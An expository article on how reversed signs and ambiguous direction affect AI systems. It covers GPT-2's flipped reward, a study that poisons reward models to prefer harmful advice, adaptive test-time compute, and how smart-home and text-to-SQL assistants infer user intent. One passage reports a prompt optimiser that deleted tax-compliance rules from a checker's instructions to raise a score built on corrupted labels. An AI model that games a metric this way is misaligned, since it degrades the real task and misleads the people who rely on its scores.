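*The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, the script of an educational video, describes a feedback loop that more human feedback would not have fixed. As people gave explicit text low ratings, the reward model learned more about what they disliked, and the bug pushed GPT-2 further towards it. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line. With such a mechanism, the people rating the text could have stopped the training.

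### The mathematics of a reversed reward

Let p(y) be the probability that the original model writes reply y, r(y) the reward for that reply, and b the strength of the penalty. Training looks for a new set of probabilities, called a *policy* and written π, that maximises

(average of r under π) − b × KL(π‖p).

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, KL(π‖p), measures how far the new policy π has moved from the original model p. It is the average of log(π(y)/p(y)) over the replies y that the new policy produces. It is zero if the two are identical, and large if the new policy often produces replies that the original model almost never would.

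The best policy is

π*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/b) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof. Rearranging the definition of the divergence from π* shows that

(average of r under π) − b × KL(π‖p) = b log Z − b × KL(π‖π*).

The first term on the right is fixed. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so the expression is largest there.

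If a bug reverses only the sign of the reward, the best policy becomes proportional to p(y) exp(−r(y)/b). Suppose the original model is equally likely to write a friendly reply, with a reward of +1, and a hostile one, with a reward of −1. If b is 0.5, the correct formula multiplies the friendly reply's probability by exp(2), or 7.39, and the hostile reply's by exp(−2), or 0.14. After dividing by Z, the friendly reply has a probability of 98%. With the reward reversed, the hostile reply has a probability of 98% instead.

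Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as an application of Bayes' rule. The original model supplies the prior probabilities and the reward acts as evidence. In the example, the evidence multiplies the odds of a friendly reply by about 55. Reversing the reward inverts this likelihood ratio, so the odds are divided by about 55 instead.

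The penalty protects against a reversed reward only by limiting all change. If b is 2, the favoured reply gets only 73% of the probability, whether it is friendly or hostile. Real training can also stop short of the best policy. Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap after two million practice continuations, though more training largely closed it.

The formula applies beyond GPT-2. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) uses it both for training on human preferences and for training on rewards that a program can check, such as whether an answer is correct. The two differ only in the source of the reward, so reversing the reward would have the same effect on the best policy in both.

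### Why GPT-2 didn't write gibberish

If both the reward and the penalty have the wrong sign, training maximises the negative of the original expression. By the equation above, this maximises the divergence from π*, the policy the researchers wanted. The model does this by always writing the reply that π* would be least likely to produce, which will usually be nonsense.

To see this in the example, add a gibberish reply with a reward of 0 and a probability of one in a million under the original model:

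| Reward | Penalty | Reply that training favours |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Friendly, 98% |
| Reversed | Correct | Hostile, 98% |
| Correct | Reversed | Gibberish, 100% |
| Reversed | Reversed | Gibberish, 100% |

In the last row, a model that always writes the hostile reply gets 1 point from the reversed reward and about 0.35 points for diverging from the original model. A model that always writes gibberish gets no points from the reward but 0.5 × log(1,000,000), or about 6.9 points, for diverging.

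The gap would be much larger with real text. GPT-2 wrote continuations of 24 tokens (words or parts of words), choosing each token from 50,257 options. That allows about 10¹¹³ continuations, so at least one must have a probability of 10⁻¹¹³ or less. With b at 0.5, a model that always wrote that one would earn about 130 points or more for divergence. The reward could hardly outweigh that, because the researchers had scaled it to a standard deviation of 1 on the original model's text.

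Ziegler and colleagues report that their bug flipped the sign of both the reward and the penalty, yet the text stayed fluent. The penalty probably changed sign twice. In their method, the total reward already includes the penalty, so reversing the total reverses both parts and should produce gibberish. A second reversal of the penalty alone would restore its sign and leave only the reward reversed. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd* reconstructs the bug this way, but notes that OpenAI never revealed the exact details.

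On this account, the second sign error made the result worse. Gibberish would have been useless, but any reader would have known that the training had failed. A fluent result, like the plausible café plan that came from a reversed profit formula, can be harder to recognise as a mistake.

### An inverted label and the missing tax rules

A system can also learn the wrong direction from its training examples. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers deliberately trained reward models on 1,000 pairs of replies labelled to rank harmful advice above sound advice. The replies in each pair were similar in length and in how cautious they were, so a model couldn't just learn to prefer the longer or more confident one. On 799 test pairs, the reward models preferred the harmful reply more often than language models trained on the same pairs did. This is worrying because a reward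 model's preferences can shape another model's training.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an accidental case from a company's contract reviews. One language model followed written instructions to check contracts for violations. An automatic optimiser, also built from language models, rewrote those instructions to raise the checker's score, which depended on how well its findings matched the decisions of human reviewers.

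A bug in the import program corrupted some of those decisions. The program looked for a particular piece of text in each record. If the text was missing, it labelled the contract as having no violation, even when the reviewer's comment described one. As a result, it labelled an agreement that lacked mandatory tax clauses as compliant.

The checker correctly reported the missing clauses, but the scoring system counted this as a false alarm. The optimiser then treated the correct finding as a fault and deleted the tax-compliance rules from the instructions. The score rose even though the checker had become worse. Wahi doesn't report how much the score rose, but the compliance tests had fewer than 20 cases each, so a single case could be worth more than five percentage points.

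Wahi's system kept a change to the instructions if the score on the training cases didn't fall. The deletion met that condition because of the wrong label. Testing on separate cases might not have caught it, since the same import bug could have mislabelled those too.

A partial reversal like this can be harder to spot than the one at OpenAI. Reading almost any of GPT-2's continuations would have revealed the problem, whereas the contract checker could still handle other violations correctly. Someone would have had to notice that the checker no longer mentioned tax, or compare the label with the reviewer's comment.

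Not every wrong label has such consequences. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) divides reward errors into harmful, benign and beneficial ones, and criticises the usual accuracy tests for treating all wrong rankings as equally harmful. Wahi's account describes private systems, mostly from single runs, and he warns against using it to estimate how common each kind of failure is.

### When uncertainty is a reason not to think longer

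A system can have the right goal and still misinterpret a signal. Many AI agents can make a decision by trying out several possible actions and choosing the one that turns out best. This takes a lot of extra computation, so designers often have the agent do it only when it is uncertain. They assume that the more uncertain the agent is, the more the extra computation will help.

*Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) tested this assumption with three small language models on six tasks. It measured uncertainty by how widely a model spread its probability over possible next tokens. The table gives the correlation between this uncertainty and the benefit of extra computation on four of the tasks. A positive number means extra computation tended to help more when the model was less certain.

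| Task | Qwen3-4B | Phi-3.5-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from several Wikipedia pages (HotpotQA) | −0.33 | +0.18 | −0.35 |
| Checking claims against Wikipedia (FEVER) | −0.12 | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Writing programs (APPS) | +0.32 | −0.02 | −0.25 |
| Shopping online (WebShop) | +0.13 | +0.34 | +0.29 |

Uncertainty was a reason for Qwen3-4B to compute more when writing programs but less when answering questions. On FEVER, the direction depended on the model. A single rule for every case would therefore be backwards in some of them.

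Li and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of uncertainty. An agent may be unsure because it has several workable options, and trying them out will help it choose. Or it may be unsure because it lacks evidence, and trying out more actions from the same poor starting point can make matters worse. If f is the share of situations of the second kind, a simplified version of their model gives

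correlation ≈ β − (α + β)f,

where β is the strength of the helpful effect and α the strength of the harmful one. If the two are equally strong, the sign changes when f passes one half.

Their test of this explanation gave mixed results. Supplying the right evidence in advance on HotpotQA raised the correlation from −0.04 to +0.31, as predicted. But restricting the evidence also raised it, to +0.12, when the correlation should have fallen.

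### What a reversed rule cost

A method called CATTS takes five votes from the model at each step and uses extra computation when they disagree. On FEVER with Qwen3-4B, CATTS used about 16 times as many tokens as an agent that never used the extra computation, but it succeeded less often (32.2% compared with 37.0%).

This comparison doesn't prove that the direction caused the failure. All five other fixed-rule methods beat 37.0% on the same task. Li and colleagues also give two figures for always using the extra computation, 59.8% and 99.8%, and either would make it a good policy on average. CATTS may have failed partly because of how it used the votes.

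A second experiment isolates the direction better. Li and colleagues built their own method, DIAL, which learns when extra computation helps. They then reversed the sign of everything it had learned and left the rest unchanged:

| Task | No extra computation | DIAL | DIAL reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 37.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% |
| HotpotQA | 49.0% | 95.2% | 58.2% |
| WebShop | 7.2% | 43.8% | 20.6% |
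| APPS | 60.5% | 73.0% | 70.5% |
| Text-based household game | 67.5% | 99.0% | 96.2% |
| Crafting game | 29.8% | 23.3% | 20.5% |

On FEVER, the reversed rule was much worse than doing nothing. On HotpotQA and WebShop, it lost 37 and 23 points but still beat doing nothing, probably because extra computation helped so often there that even a badly chosen rule benefited. In the crafting game, extra computation usually did harm, and the correct version of DIAL also did worse than doing nothing.

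### Learning the direction from outcomes

DIAL starts with 50 practice attempts at a task. At each step, it flips a coin to decide whether to use extra computation. The choice is random because a system that used extra computation only when uncertain would never learn what effect it has when the system is confident.

Whenever the coin flip triggers extra computation, DIAL makes two copies of the situation. In one, the agent takes the action it chose with the extra computation, and in the other, it takes the action it would have chosen without it. DIAL runs both copies for a few more steps and records whether the action chosen with extra computation did better.

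DIAL then fits a simple statistical model (logistic regression) to predict these results from features such as the agent's uncertainty, the number of steps so far and the amount of evidence collected. The sign of each feature's weight is the direction. A positive weight on uncertainty makes DIAL more likely to use extra computation when the agent is unsure, and a negative weight makes it less likely to. Features that don't help the prediction get a weight of zero. When the agent is doing real tasks, DIAL uses extra computation only if the predicted chance of a benefit is above 50%.

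DIAL has to repeat this practice for each combination of task and model, because the direction can change with either. It had a higher success rate than all six fixed-rule methods in 16 of the 18 combinations and tied for the highest in one more. Li and colleagues consider FEVER its weakest task, because extra computation helps most in the first few steps there and random coin flips may miss those steps.

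DIAL also uses the task's own score to decide which action did better, so, like the agent that tuned its training settings, it can't detect that its goal is backwards. If a bug reversed the score, DIAL would record harmful actions as improvements and learn to use extra computation where doing so made results worse.

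## Reading the direction from the situation

When someone tells a home assistant to "do something about the thermostat", it can often work out whether they want the temperature to go up or down from the request, the state of the home and any record of earlier requests. It can't practise on the people it serves the way DIAL practised on its tasks, making 50 attempts at each to learn when extra computation would help.

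A complaint is usually the clearest clue because it implies a change in the opposite direction. Someone who says "the blinds are too low" wants them raised. King, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Sasha*, credit this example to an earlier system by Noura and others. The word "too" shows that the blinds are below where the speaker wants them, whereas "the blinds are low" may be an idle remark. A program that matched "low" to the command "lower" would move them the wrong way.

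Complaints are harder to act on than commands, though not always because of the direction. In *TRAIL*, Masood, Vasisht and Gupta (2026) describe a smart-home system that runs entirely on a computer in the home. They had GPT-5 reword explicit commands, so that "Turn off the light in the kitchen" became "It is too bright in the kitchen". The system carried out 99.4% of the original commands exactly, but only 70.3% of those reworded as goals. An assistant that dimmed the kitchen light instead of turning it off would fail this test, even though it made the room darker, as the user wanted.

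A sensor reading is less informative than a complaint, because the assistant also needs to know what temperature the user likes. Past settings can supply an estimate of that. A complaint gives the direction without either number. (The odds formula can combine all of these cues.)

### From a complaint to a command

*SMH-Bench* (2026), by researchers at the appliance maker Midea and several universities, tests models in a simulated home. One of its complaints is that "the dining room feels like a steamer". A separate example describes a dining room with an air conditioner that is off, in heating mode and set to 18 degrees, the lowest setting it allows. Suppose the complaint comes from that room, the thermometer there reads 29 degrees, and the user normally likes it at 24. The assistant could proceed as follows:

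1. It interprets the complaint as (temperature, −). "Steamer" might also mean that the air is humid, but at 29 degrees heat is a reasonable guess.
2. It looks for devices in the dining room that can cool it. If there is a fan as well as an air conditioner, it may need to ask which one to use.
3. It checks the air conditioner's current state and finds that it is off and in heating mode.
4. It changes the mode to cooling, sets the target to 24 degrees and turns the air conditioner on.

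The number on the air conditioner goes up by six even though the room gets five degrees colder. An assistant that took "cooler" to mean "lower the number" couldn't do so, because the number is already at its minimum. One that only turned the air conditioner on would leave the room at 29 degrees, because the unit is in heating mode and set to 18. So the assistant needs to work out the direction for the room before the direction for the setting.

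### Looking up the state of the home

The first home assistants built on language models had less information about the home. King and colleagues began with a prototype that gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2 a user's request and a list of devices. The list specified the type of value each setting took, such as a number, but not its current value. When a user said "help me wind down", GPT-4 dimmed the lights and set the thermostat to 68°F (20°C). Raters liked this plan, but without the current temperature, GPT-4 could not determine whether that setting would warm the room or cool it.

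Across 40 requests in three simulated homes, 47% of the plans got consistently high ratings, and raters disagreed about another 40%. Some bad plans used an irrelevant device, such as a smart speaker to stop the cleaning. King and colleagues then built Sasha, which splits the reasoning into several steps and makes this kind of mistake less often. All of these models are several generations old.

*SMH-Bench* gave 13 newer models 1,100 tasks, of which 150 had an ambiguous intent. These included 50 complaints ("The room is too dark"), 50 descriptions of a situation ("I am going to rest for a while") and 50 requests with a missing detail ("Use the oven to heat up my lunch"). Each model tried two versions of the tasks. In the one-shot version, it received the full state of the home and had to answer immediately. In the interactive version, it started with only a list of rooms and devices, but could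 look up their states, send commands and see the results. It could ask the user a question in either version.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 61.3% of the ambiguous tasks in the one-shot version and 91.3% in the interactive one. Twelve of the 13 models did better in the interactive version, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 72.7% to 92.0%. The one-shot version already included everything the models could look up, so extra information about the home can't explain these gains.

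The results for homes of different sizes suggest one explanation:

| Home | Average number of devices | Sonnet 4.6, one-shot | Sonnet 4.6, interactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 5.5 | 76.0% | 93.3% |
| Medium | 35 | 44.4% | 86.7% |
| Complex | 135 | 50.0% | 93.3% |

Sonnet gained about 17 points in the simple homes and more than 40 in the others. A model given the state of 135 devices at once may have trouble finding the two or three facts that matter, and looking up a single room leaves out most of the rest. But part of the gain may be unrelated to understanding the request. The one-shot version required answers in a strict format, and 58 of Sonnet's roughly 250 one-shot errors across all 1,100 tasks were failed requests or answers that the scoring program couldn't read. In another 46, Sonnet acted when it should have asked a question.

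We don't know how often the models chose the wrong direction. The prompts for both versions tell the model to ask a question if a "direction is missing", so the researchers evidently considered the problem. But their list of possible omissions (room, device, mode, value, duration and time) doesn't include direction. The scoring doesn't distinguish wrong-direction errors from other errors either. In the dark room example, the answer is correct only if two lights are at 80% and the curtains are fully open, so raising a light to 60% and turning it down would both count as failures.

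### What past requests can restore

People often leave things out because they have said them before. *PEC-Home* (Shan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 7,120 simulated commands to test whether models can fill such gaps. Each conversation starts with a complete command, such as one to turn on the bedroom air conditioner at 10 pm and set it to 26 degrees. The next three commands leave out more and more, ending with "Could you take care of it for me tonight?"

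The table shows how often GPT-4o carried out the intended command in households of three people with different preferences. In the last column, GPT-4o also received the three past commands most similar to the new one and what the assistant did in response.

| Level | What the user leaves out | Without history | With history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 56% | 93% |
| 2 | The room | 5% | 93% |
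| 3 | The room, the operation and its value | 1% | 76% |
| 4 | Everything except the device | 1% | 56% |

Past commands helped GPT-4o even when the new command was complete, probably because they showed it what form its answer should take. At level 2, they almost completely made up for the room missing from the command.

At level 3, the request no longer states the direction. The user says something like "Make it comfortable for tonight", and the assistant can infer the direction by comparing a past setting of 26 degrees with the present temperature. GPT-4o may have got the direction right more than 76% of the time, since an answer of 25 degrees instead of 26, or the wrong room, would also count as a failure. The researchers examined 100 failures by a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and attributed 38 to ignoring the history it had received and 39 to a missing or wrong room. Only 13 involved a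 wrong value, and some of those were times in the wrong format.

A past setting can also be unsuitable for current conditions. In the other part of the dataset, each user has two preferences for the same device, and the assistant must use sensor readings to decide which one applies. With history, GPT-4o's success rate was lower there, at 61% for level 3 and 51% for level 4. Someone who likes the air conditioner at 26 degrees on a mild night may want it at 22 in a heatwave, so copying even that person's own last setting could be wrong.

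Shan and colleagues left out models that reason before answering, because a home assistant has to respond quickly. Newer models seem to use history better. On the 100 tasks in *SMH-Bench* that depend on a user's earlier requests or stored preferences, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 88% of the time in the one-shot version and 86% in the interactive one. These tasks differ from the ones Shan and colleagues used, so this is only a rough comparison with GPT-4o.

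How a system stores the history also matters. TRAIL saves each preference as a value for a particular setting, sometimes with a situation attached, such as 40% brightness for reading. If the user later asks for "my usual" while reading, TRAIL looks up the 40%. The light dims if it was at 80% and brightens if it was at 20%, though the user never mentioned a direction. This memory raised TRAIL's success on requests that depend on earlier turns from 27.7% to 75.6%. A similar-sized model with the whole conversation in its prompt reached 42.5%.

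### Turning "cooler" into a number

Most thermostats take a command such as "set the temperature to 19", not "make it cooler". A system that has worked out the direction therefore still has to convert it into a number. When the user states an amount, TRAIL uses simple arithmetic:

new value = current value + signed change.

At 21 degrees, "2 degrees cooler" becomes 21 + (−2) = 19. Ordinary code does the sum, and TRAIL rejects the request if the result is outside the device's range.

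This is more reliable than having a small language model write the number directly. Masood and colleagues gave the same request to three versions of Qwen2.5. The largest correctly answered 19, but the other two answered 18 and 20, changing the value in the right direction by the wrong amount. On 200 requests whose correct response depended on the device's current value, TRAIL got 99.5% right, compared with 47.5% for the best of the other systems. These requests are close to a fully specified control, because the user states both the direction and the amount. The researchers also instructed GPT-5 to keep the direction of every relative change when rewording commands.

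TRAIL does worse when the user leaves out the amount. Asked to "make it a bit warmer" at 21 degrees, it chose 26 instead of the expected 22. For requests like this, it picks from a few values spread across the thermostat's whole range and then narrows the choice. Some of those values are below 21, so the procedure doesn't guarantee that the room will get warmer. Allowing only values above the current one would rule out a change in the wrong direction here, and the model would only have to choose the amount.

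TRAIL also has a safeguard that probably wouldn't catch a missing direction. TRAIL multiplies its confidence scores for the room, the device and the operation, and does not act if the product is below 0.27. It chooses the value only after this check. If a user in a home with one thermostat said "adjust the thermostat", TRAIL could assign near-certain confidence to setting the temperature, pass the check, and then change the temperature in the wrong direction.

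### When context stops being reliable

One resident may put on a jumper only when she is cold, while another wears one all year. The jumper therefore has a different likelihood ratio for each of them in the odds formula. An assistant that has repeatedly misjudged the second resident should stop relying on the jumper and ask which direction the resident wants.

*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models adapt to a speaker in this way. The models built coloured block structures from the instructions of two speakers, Pia and Lisa. Each speaker gave 20 instructions, 12 of which left out a colour or a number. The natural assumption is that the missing detail matches the previous structure, so after a stack of three blue blocks, "stack two blocks" means two blue ones. That assumption was always right for Pia, but for only four of Lisa's 12 incomplete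 instructions. After every attempt, the model saw the structure the speaker had wanted.

In the first experiment, the models rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and couldn't ask questions. The table shows how often they followed the context when an instruction was incomplete, and how much lower their confidence was with Lisa.

| Model | Followed context with Pia | Followed context with Lisa | Drop in confidence with Lisa |
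|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98% | 79% | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 70% | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 92% | 0.1 |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini relied less on context with Lisa, but Claude hardly changed. All three remained confident about Lisa's complete instructions, so they didn't treat her as generally unreliable. People did the same, and their confidence in her incomplete instructions fell further than any model's.

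Following the context less often doesn't help much if the alternative is another guess. In the second experiment, the models could ask one question per instruction. The scoring was the same as for the block-building agent described earlier (10 points for a correct structure, −10 for a wrong one and −5 for a question), so guessing was again better than asking only if the guess had more than a 75% chance of being right. Following the context was always right with Pia and right a third of the time with Lisa, so a builder who had learned this would ask Lisa about all 12 incomplete instructions and Pia about none.

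No model came close:

| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

GPT-5.1 never asked Lisa a question, even though its confidence ratings had fallen the most with her. A builder who always follows the context loses 40 points on Lisa's 12 incomplete instructions, while one who always asks gains 60. Gemini made the opposite mistake and lost about 59 points by asking Pia questions that were unnecessary because she was reliable.

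The 40 people who asked at least one question (half of the sample) did adjust to the speaker, asking after 37.1% of Lisa's instructions and 27.5% of Pia's. The comparison with the models isn't quite fair, because people lost no points for asking and never got an answer. They also asked Pia many unnecessary questions, but they still asked Lisa about a third more often than Pia, compared with 12% more often for Claude and 2% for Gemini.

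When Bila and colleagues asked the models to compare the speakers, all three correctly reported that Pia was easier to follow. But they said this was because Lisa left out more information. In fact, both speakers left out the same amount, and a listener could fill Pia's gaps more safely. Newer models have since replaced all three, and the missing details were colours and numbers, so the study shows a weakness to look for in tests of direction but not how common it is there.

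### Words that point both ways

Context can also help when the direction word itself has two readings. In the study described earlier, 61% of people thought a Wednesday meeting "moved forward two days" would be on Friday, and the rest thought it would be on Monday.

The surrounding words can influence the choice. In a 1998 experiment by McGlone and Harding, described in Feist and Duffy's *Moving beyond Next Wednesday* (2015), people first read sentences in which people move through time, such as "we passed the deadline two days ago", or sentences in which events do, such as "the deadline passed two days ago". They then tended to interpret the meeting sentence from the same perspective, choosing Friday after the first kind and Monday after the second.

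This influence isn't good evidence about when the meeting is, because a sentence about an unrelated deadline can change a reader's answer without giving her any information about the organiser's plans. A calendar assistant would do better to look for facts that make one day more likely. The meeting has probably moved to Friday if the organiser is on a flight all Monday, and to Monday if she adds that the client needs an answer sooner. Without such facts, the assistant should ask for the new date, because a wrong guess would put the meeting four days early or late.

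No published study seems to have tested how language models interpret the meeting sentence. The closest work is *Structured yet Bounded Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), in which models rated how similar the present moment was to an event as "now" moved along a timeline. The paper tests whether models can follow a changing present, but not which way they would move a meeting.

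When a user says "turn up the air conditioning", the state of the room often shows whether she wants more cooling or a higher temperature. If the room is at 29 degrees, she almost certainly wants more cooling, so the assistant should lower the target temperature. If it is at 17 degrees with the cooling on, she more likely wants the target temperature raised.

The air conditioner's mode matters too. If it is heating the room, more output and a higher temperature both make the room warmer, so the assistant doesn't need to know which she meant. If it is cooling a room at 23 degrees, the two meanings call for opposite changes, and the room's temperature does little to show which she wants. The assistant could then ask whether she wants the room warmer or cooler, or make a small change and say what it did: "I've set it to 22 to cool the room."

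## Requests that leave out which quantity to change

An assistant that asks "Warmer or cooler?" has already inferred that the user is talking about temperature, but a request to "make the report better" doesn't specify which quantity to change. The user may want the report shorter, clearer or more complete, and the assistant can't choose a direction until it knows which quantity the user means. In the notation of the first section, the request is (?, ?).

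Suppose the report is for a company's board. It is 12 pages long and answers eight of the ten questions the board sent in advance. Two pages on the risks of a new warehouse answer one of those eight questions. The assistant is considering whether to cut those two pages.

| What the user means by "better" | Before the cut | After the cut | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 12 pages | 10 pages | Better |
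| More complete | 8 questions answered | 7 questions answered | Worse |

If the user means length, she almost certainly wants fewer pages, and the assistant should cut the warehouse pages. If she means completeness, she wants more answers, and the assistant should keep those pages and write about the two missing questions. Each direction is easy to infer, but the edits are opposite. If she means clarity, either edit could be right, because the report may be easier to follow without the warehouse pages, or a later page may make no sense without them.

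Some edits help no matter which quantity she wanted to change. If another page only repeats the introduction, cutting it makes the report shorter without losing an answer. The assistant can make that cut right away and ask her only about the warehouse pages.

### Database questions with several readings

This kind of gap is easier to measure in database questions, because each reading becomes a different query. *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Show the top customers", which could mean top by revenue, number of orders or frequency. These rankings can differ, since the customer who spends the most may order only once a year.

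They list six ways in which the wording of a request can leave the user's aim unclear:

| Type of ambiguity | Example | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | "Show bills" | Invoices or proposed laws |
| Syntactic | "Get orders for customers from 2020" | Whether 2020 describes the orders or the customers |
| Semantic | "Recent transactions" | How recent |
| Schema linking | "List users by status" | Account status or login status |
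| Query intent | "Show the top customers" | Revenue, number of orders or frequency |
| Knowledge linking | "Get Impact Score" | Which score in the documentation |

"Top customers" is the closest match to a missing quantity. "Recent transactions" names the quantity, time, but leaves out the cut-off.

Huo and colleagues treat direction as less important. They put it in a separate group with rounding and empty values, for requests where the user's aim is clear but several queries would fit. Their category for missing sort orders covers only queries that return the full list, where a reversed order does the least harm.

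*AmbiSQL* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes seven types of ambiguity. Three concern the database: which column, stored value or operation the user means. The other four concern knowledge that a language model has to supply, such as whether "after the 2018 World Cup" means after the final or after the end of that year.

One of their examples shows why a model has to choose the quantity before the direction. The "oldest user" may be the one with the greatest age or the one who registered earliest. A query for the greatest age sorts from high to low, but a query for the earliest registration date sorts from low to high. A model that settled on "high to low" before choosing the column could return the user who registered most recently. "Largest city" may also refer to two quantities, area or population, but the query sorts from high to low either way.

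Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ARCS*, sort ambiguities into eight types by their source (the meaning of a phrase or the grammar of the sentence) and by what differs between the possible readings (the column, table, value or calculation used).

Their questions often contain several ambiguities at once. "Report the total revenue for each nation in 1995" has four:

- revenue before or after discounts
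- with or without returned items
- the customer's nation or the supplier's
- at least four dates that could fall in 1995, including the order date and the date of receipt

That makes at least 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32 readings. Each produces a table of countries and amounts of money, so a manager couldn't tell from its appearance which reading she had received.

### How the datasets fix the intended reading

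A test can mark an answer wrong only if it specifies what the user meant. Huo and colleagues began with clear questions that already had correct queries, then made the wording vague. For each ambiguity, they kept the piece of the query that resolves it, such as "age > 80" for "elderly people". A simulated user consults that piece when a model asks a question. Annotators also had to make sure the vague version was impossible to solve without the missing details and that an expert could solve it with them.

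Ding and colleagues took 40 ambiguous questions from existing benchmarks and had people record the intended meaning of each. They demonstrate a system that asks users multiple-choice questions, but they report no success rates.

Hu and colleagues wrote down every realistic reading of 101 questions, with a query for each reading, which took about two and a half hours per question. They then drew the intended reading at random. A person chose the number for any threshold, such as the age below which someone is "young". They drew several times for each question, producing 311 tasks.

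The random draw makes ARCS a good test of whether a model detects ambiguities and asks about them, but a poor test of how well it guesses. For example, most people who ask for total revenue may mean revenue after discounts. If so, a model that assumed this meaning would often be right in an office but would gain no advantage on ARCS.

### Success with and without clarification

Hu and colleagues tested each model in two ways. In one test, the model received the intended reading along with the question. In the other, the model had to list the ambiguous phrases and their possible readings. A simulated user then picked from the list, and the model wrote the query.

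| Model | Correct when given the intended reading | Correct when it had to find the ambiguities | Found every ambiguity and reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 74.6% | 51.8% | 40.8% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 57.9% | 59.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67.9% | 38.6% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.3% | 44.1% | 26.4% |

GPT-6 Sol wrote the best queries when it was told what the user meant. Without that help, GPT-5 did better, probably because it missed fewer ambiguities. But whenever GPT-5's list of options included everything the annotators had found, it also included extras that a real user would have to read through.

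All of these tests let the model consult the user to some extent. In the most restrictive one, o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, could ask only one question. It got 31.5% of the tasks right, compared with 43.7% when it could ask unlimited questions and 62.1% when it received the intended reading in advance. Unlimited questions closed about two-fifths of the gap between asking one question and having the intended reading. Giving the simulated user a list of readings to choose from worked about as well as open questions (42.4%) and took roughly half the effort, judging by how much the user had to read and write.

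Success rates in BIRD-INTERACT are much lower, partly because the tasks also involve missing documentation and untidy data. Each task consists of a vague request and a follow-up that builds on it. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship at the time, completed 14.5% of the vague requests in a fixed dialogue and 29.2% when it could explore the database and ask questions in any order. It completed both the request and the follow-up in 8.7% of tasks in the fixed dialogue and 17.0% in the freer setting.

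Huo and colleagues suspected that GPT-5's weakness in the fixed dialogue was asking questions rather than writing queries. When they gave it the clarifications that two other models had obtained, its success rate rose significantly. They also examined 50 failures by the tested models and attributed over 80% to incomplete clarification. Each task contains about four ambiguities, but the models asked only about one question per task.

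Many of these failures would be hard for a user to spot. In ARCS, one of the two most common errors was a correct query for a reading the user didn't intend. Such a query runs without an error message and returns a believable answer.

A model can sometimes avoid both guessing and asking by covering every reading of a request. Hu and colleagues, for example, count an answer as correct if it gives revenue both before and after discounts. This is sensible for two readings but impractical for 32. It also works less well when the user wants something changed, because someone still has to choose between, say, a shorter report and a more complete one.

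### Examples that fit two rules

People often show a model what they want with examples, which can also leave out the quantity to change. Suppose a user shows an assistant two edits she liked, and both made the text shorter and the words simpler. The assistant can't tell whether she cares about length or vocabulary. It will have to choose when putting a technical term in simpler words would make the text longer.

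Tamkin, Handa and colleagues studied this in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022), using sentences such as "The researcher is in the museum", which mentions both a person and an indoor place. A hidden rule labelled each sentence X or Y according to just one of these features. People and models saw one example of each label and then labelled a new sentence. Each model did this 720 times with an instruction that named the feature and 720 times with one that didn't.

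When they weren't told which feature mattered, people and many of the models scored about 50%, as they would by guessing. Once told, people scored 100% on five of the six tasks, and two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, did nearly as well. The other models still did poorly. When the rule depended on whether the sentence contained "not", however, people scored 100% even without being told. They apparently share a default about which feature matters, and the models didn't have it.

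More examples can also reveal the rule. If the two features vary independently and each is present half the time, every example after the first has a 50% chance of ruling one out. The chance that both rules still fit after five examples is (1/2)⁴, or about 6%. Tamkin and colleagues gave up to 20 examples. In this test, text-davinci-002 did significantly better than the human participants, but every model fell well short of an ideal learner, which makes no mistakes once only one rule fits the examples.

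After training on 272 ambiguous examples, davinci, an ordinary GPT-3 model, caught up with text-davinci-002 on features it hadn't been trained on. Training on similar examples without the ambiguity made no difference.

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) studied which rule a model follows when its examples fit two rules equally well. They gave two GPT-3 models 16 such examples. For instance, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review. They then tested the models on 1,200 texts for which the rules disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews. Both models generally sorted reviews by whether they were positive, rather than by topic, length or punctuation. The models showed no clear preference between sorting online comments by toxicity and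 sorting them by features such as the religion mentioned.

The researchers then tried to steer the models towards the less usual rule, such as length instead of sentiment. The table shows how often the models followed that rule, averaged over all datasets.

| Help given | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| An instruction naming the rule | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| Meaningful labels, such as "short" and "long" | 62.5% | 54.9% |
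| An explanation after each example | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Some examples that fit only the intended rule | 65.5% | 51.6% |

Even when the instruction named the rule, text-davinci-002 followed it only slightly more than half the time. The model had a strong default, and stating the intended feature didn't reliably override it.

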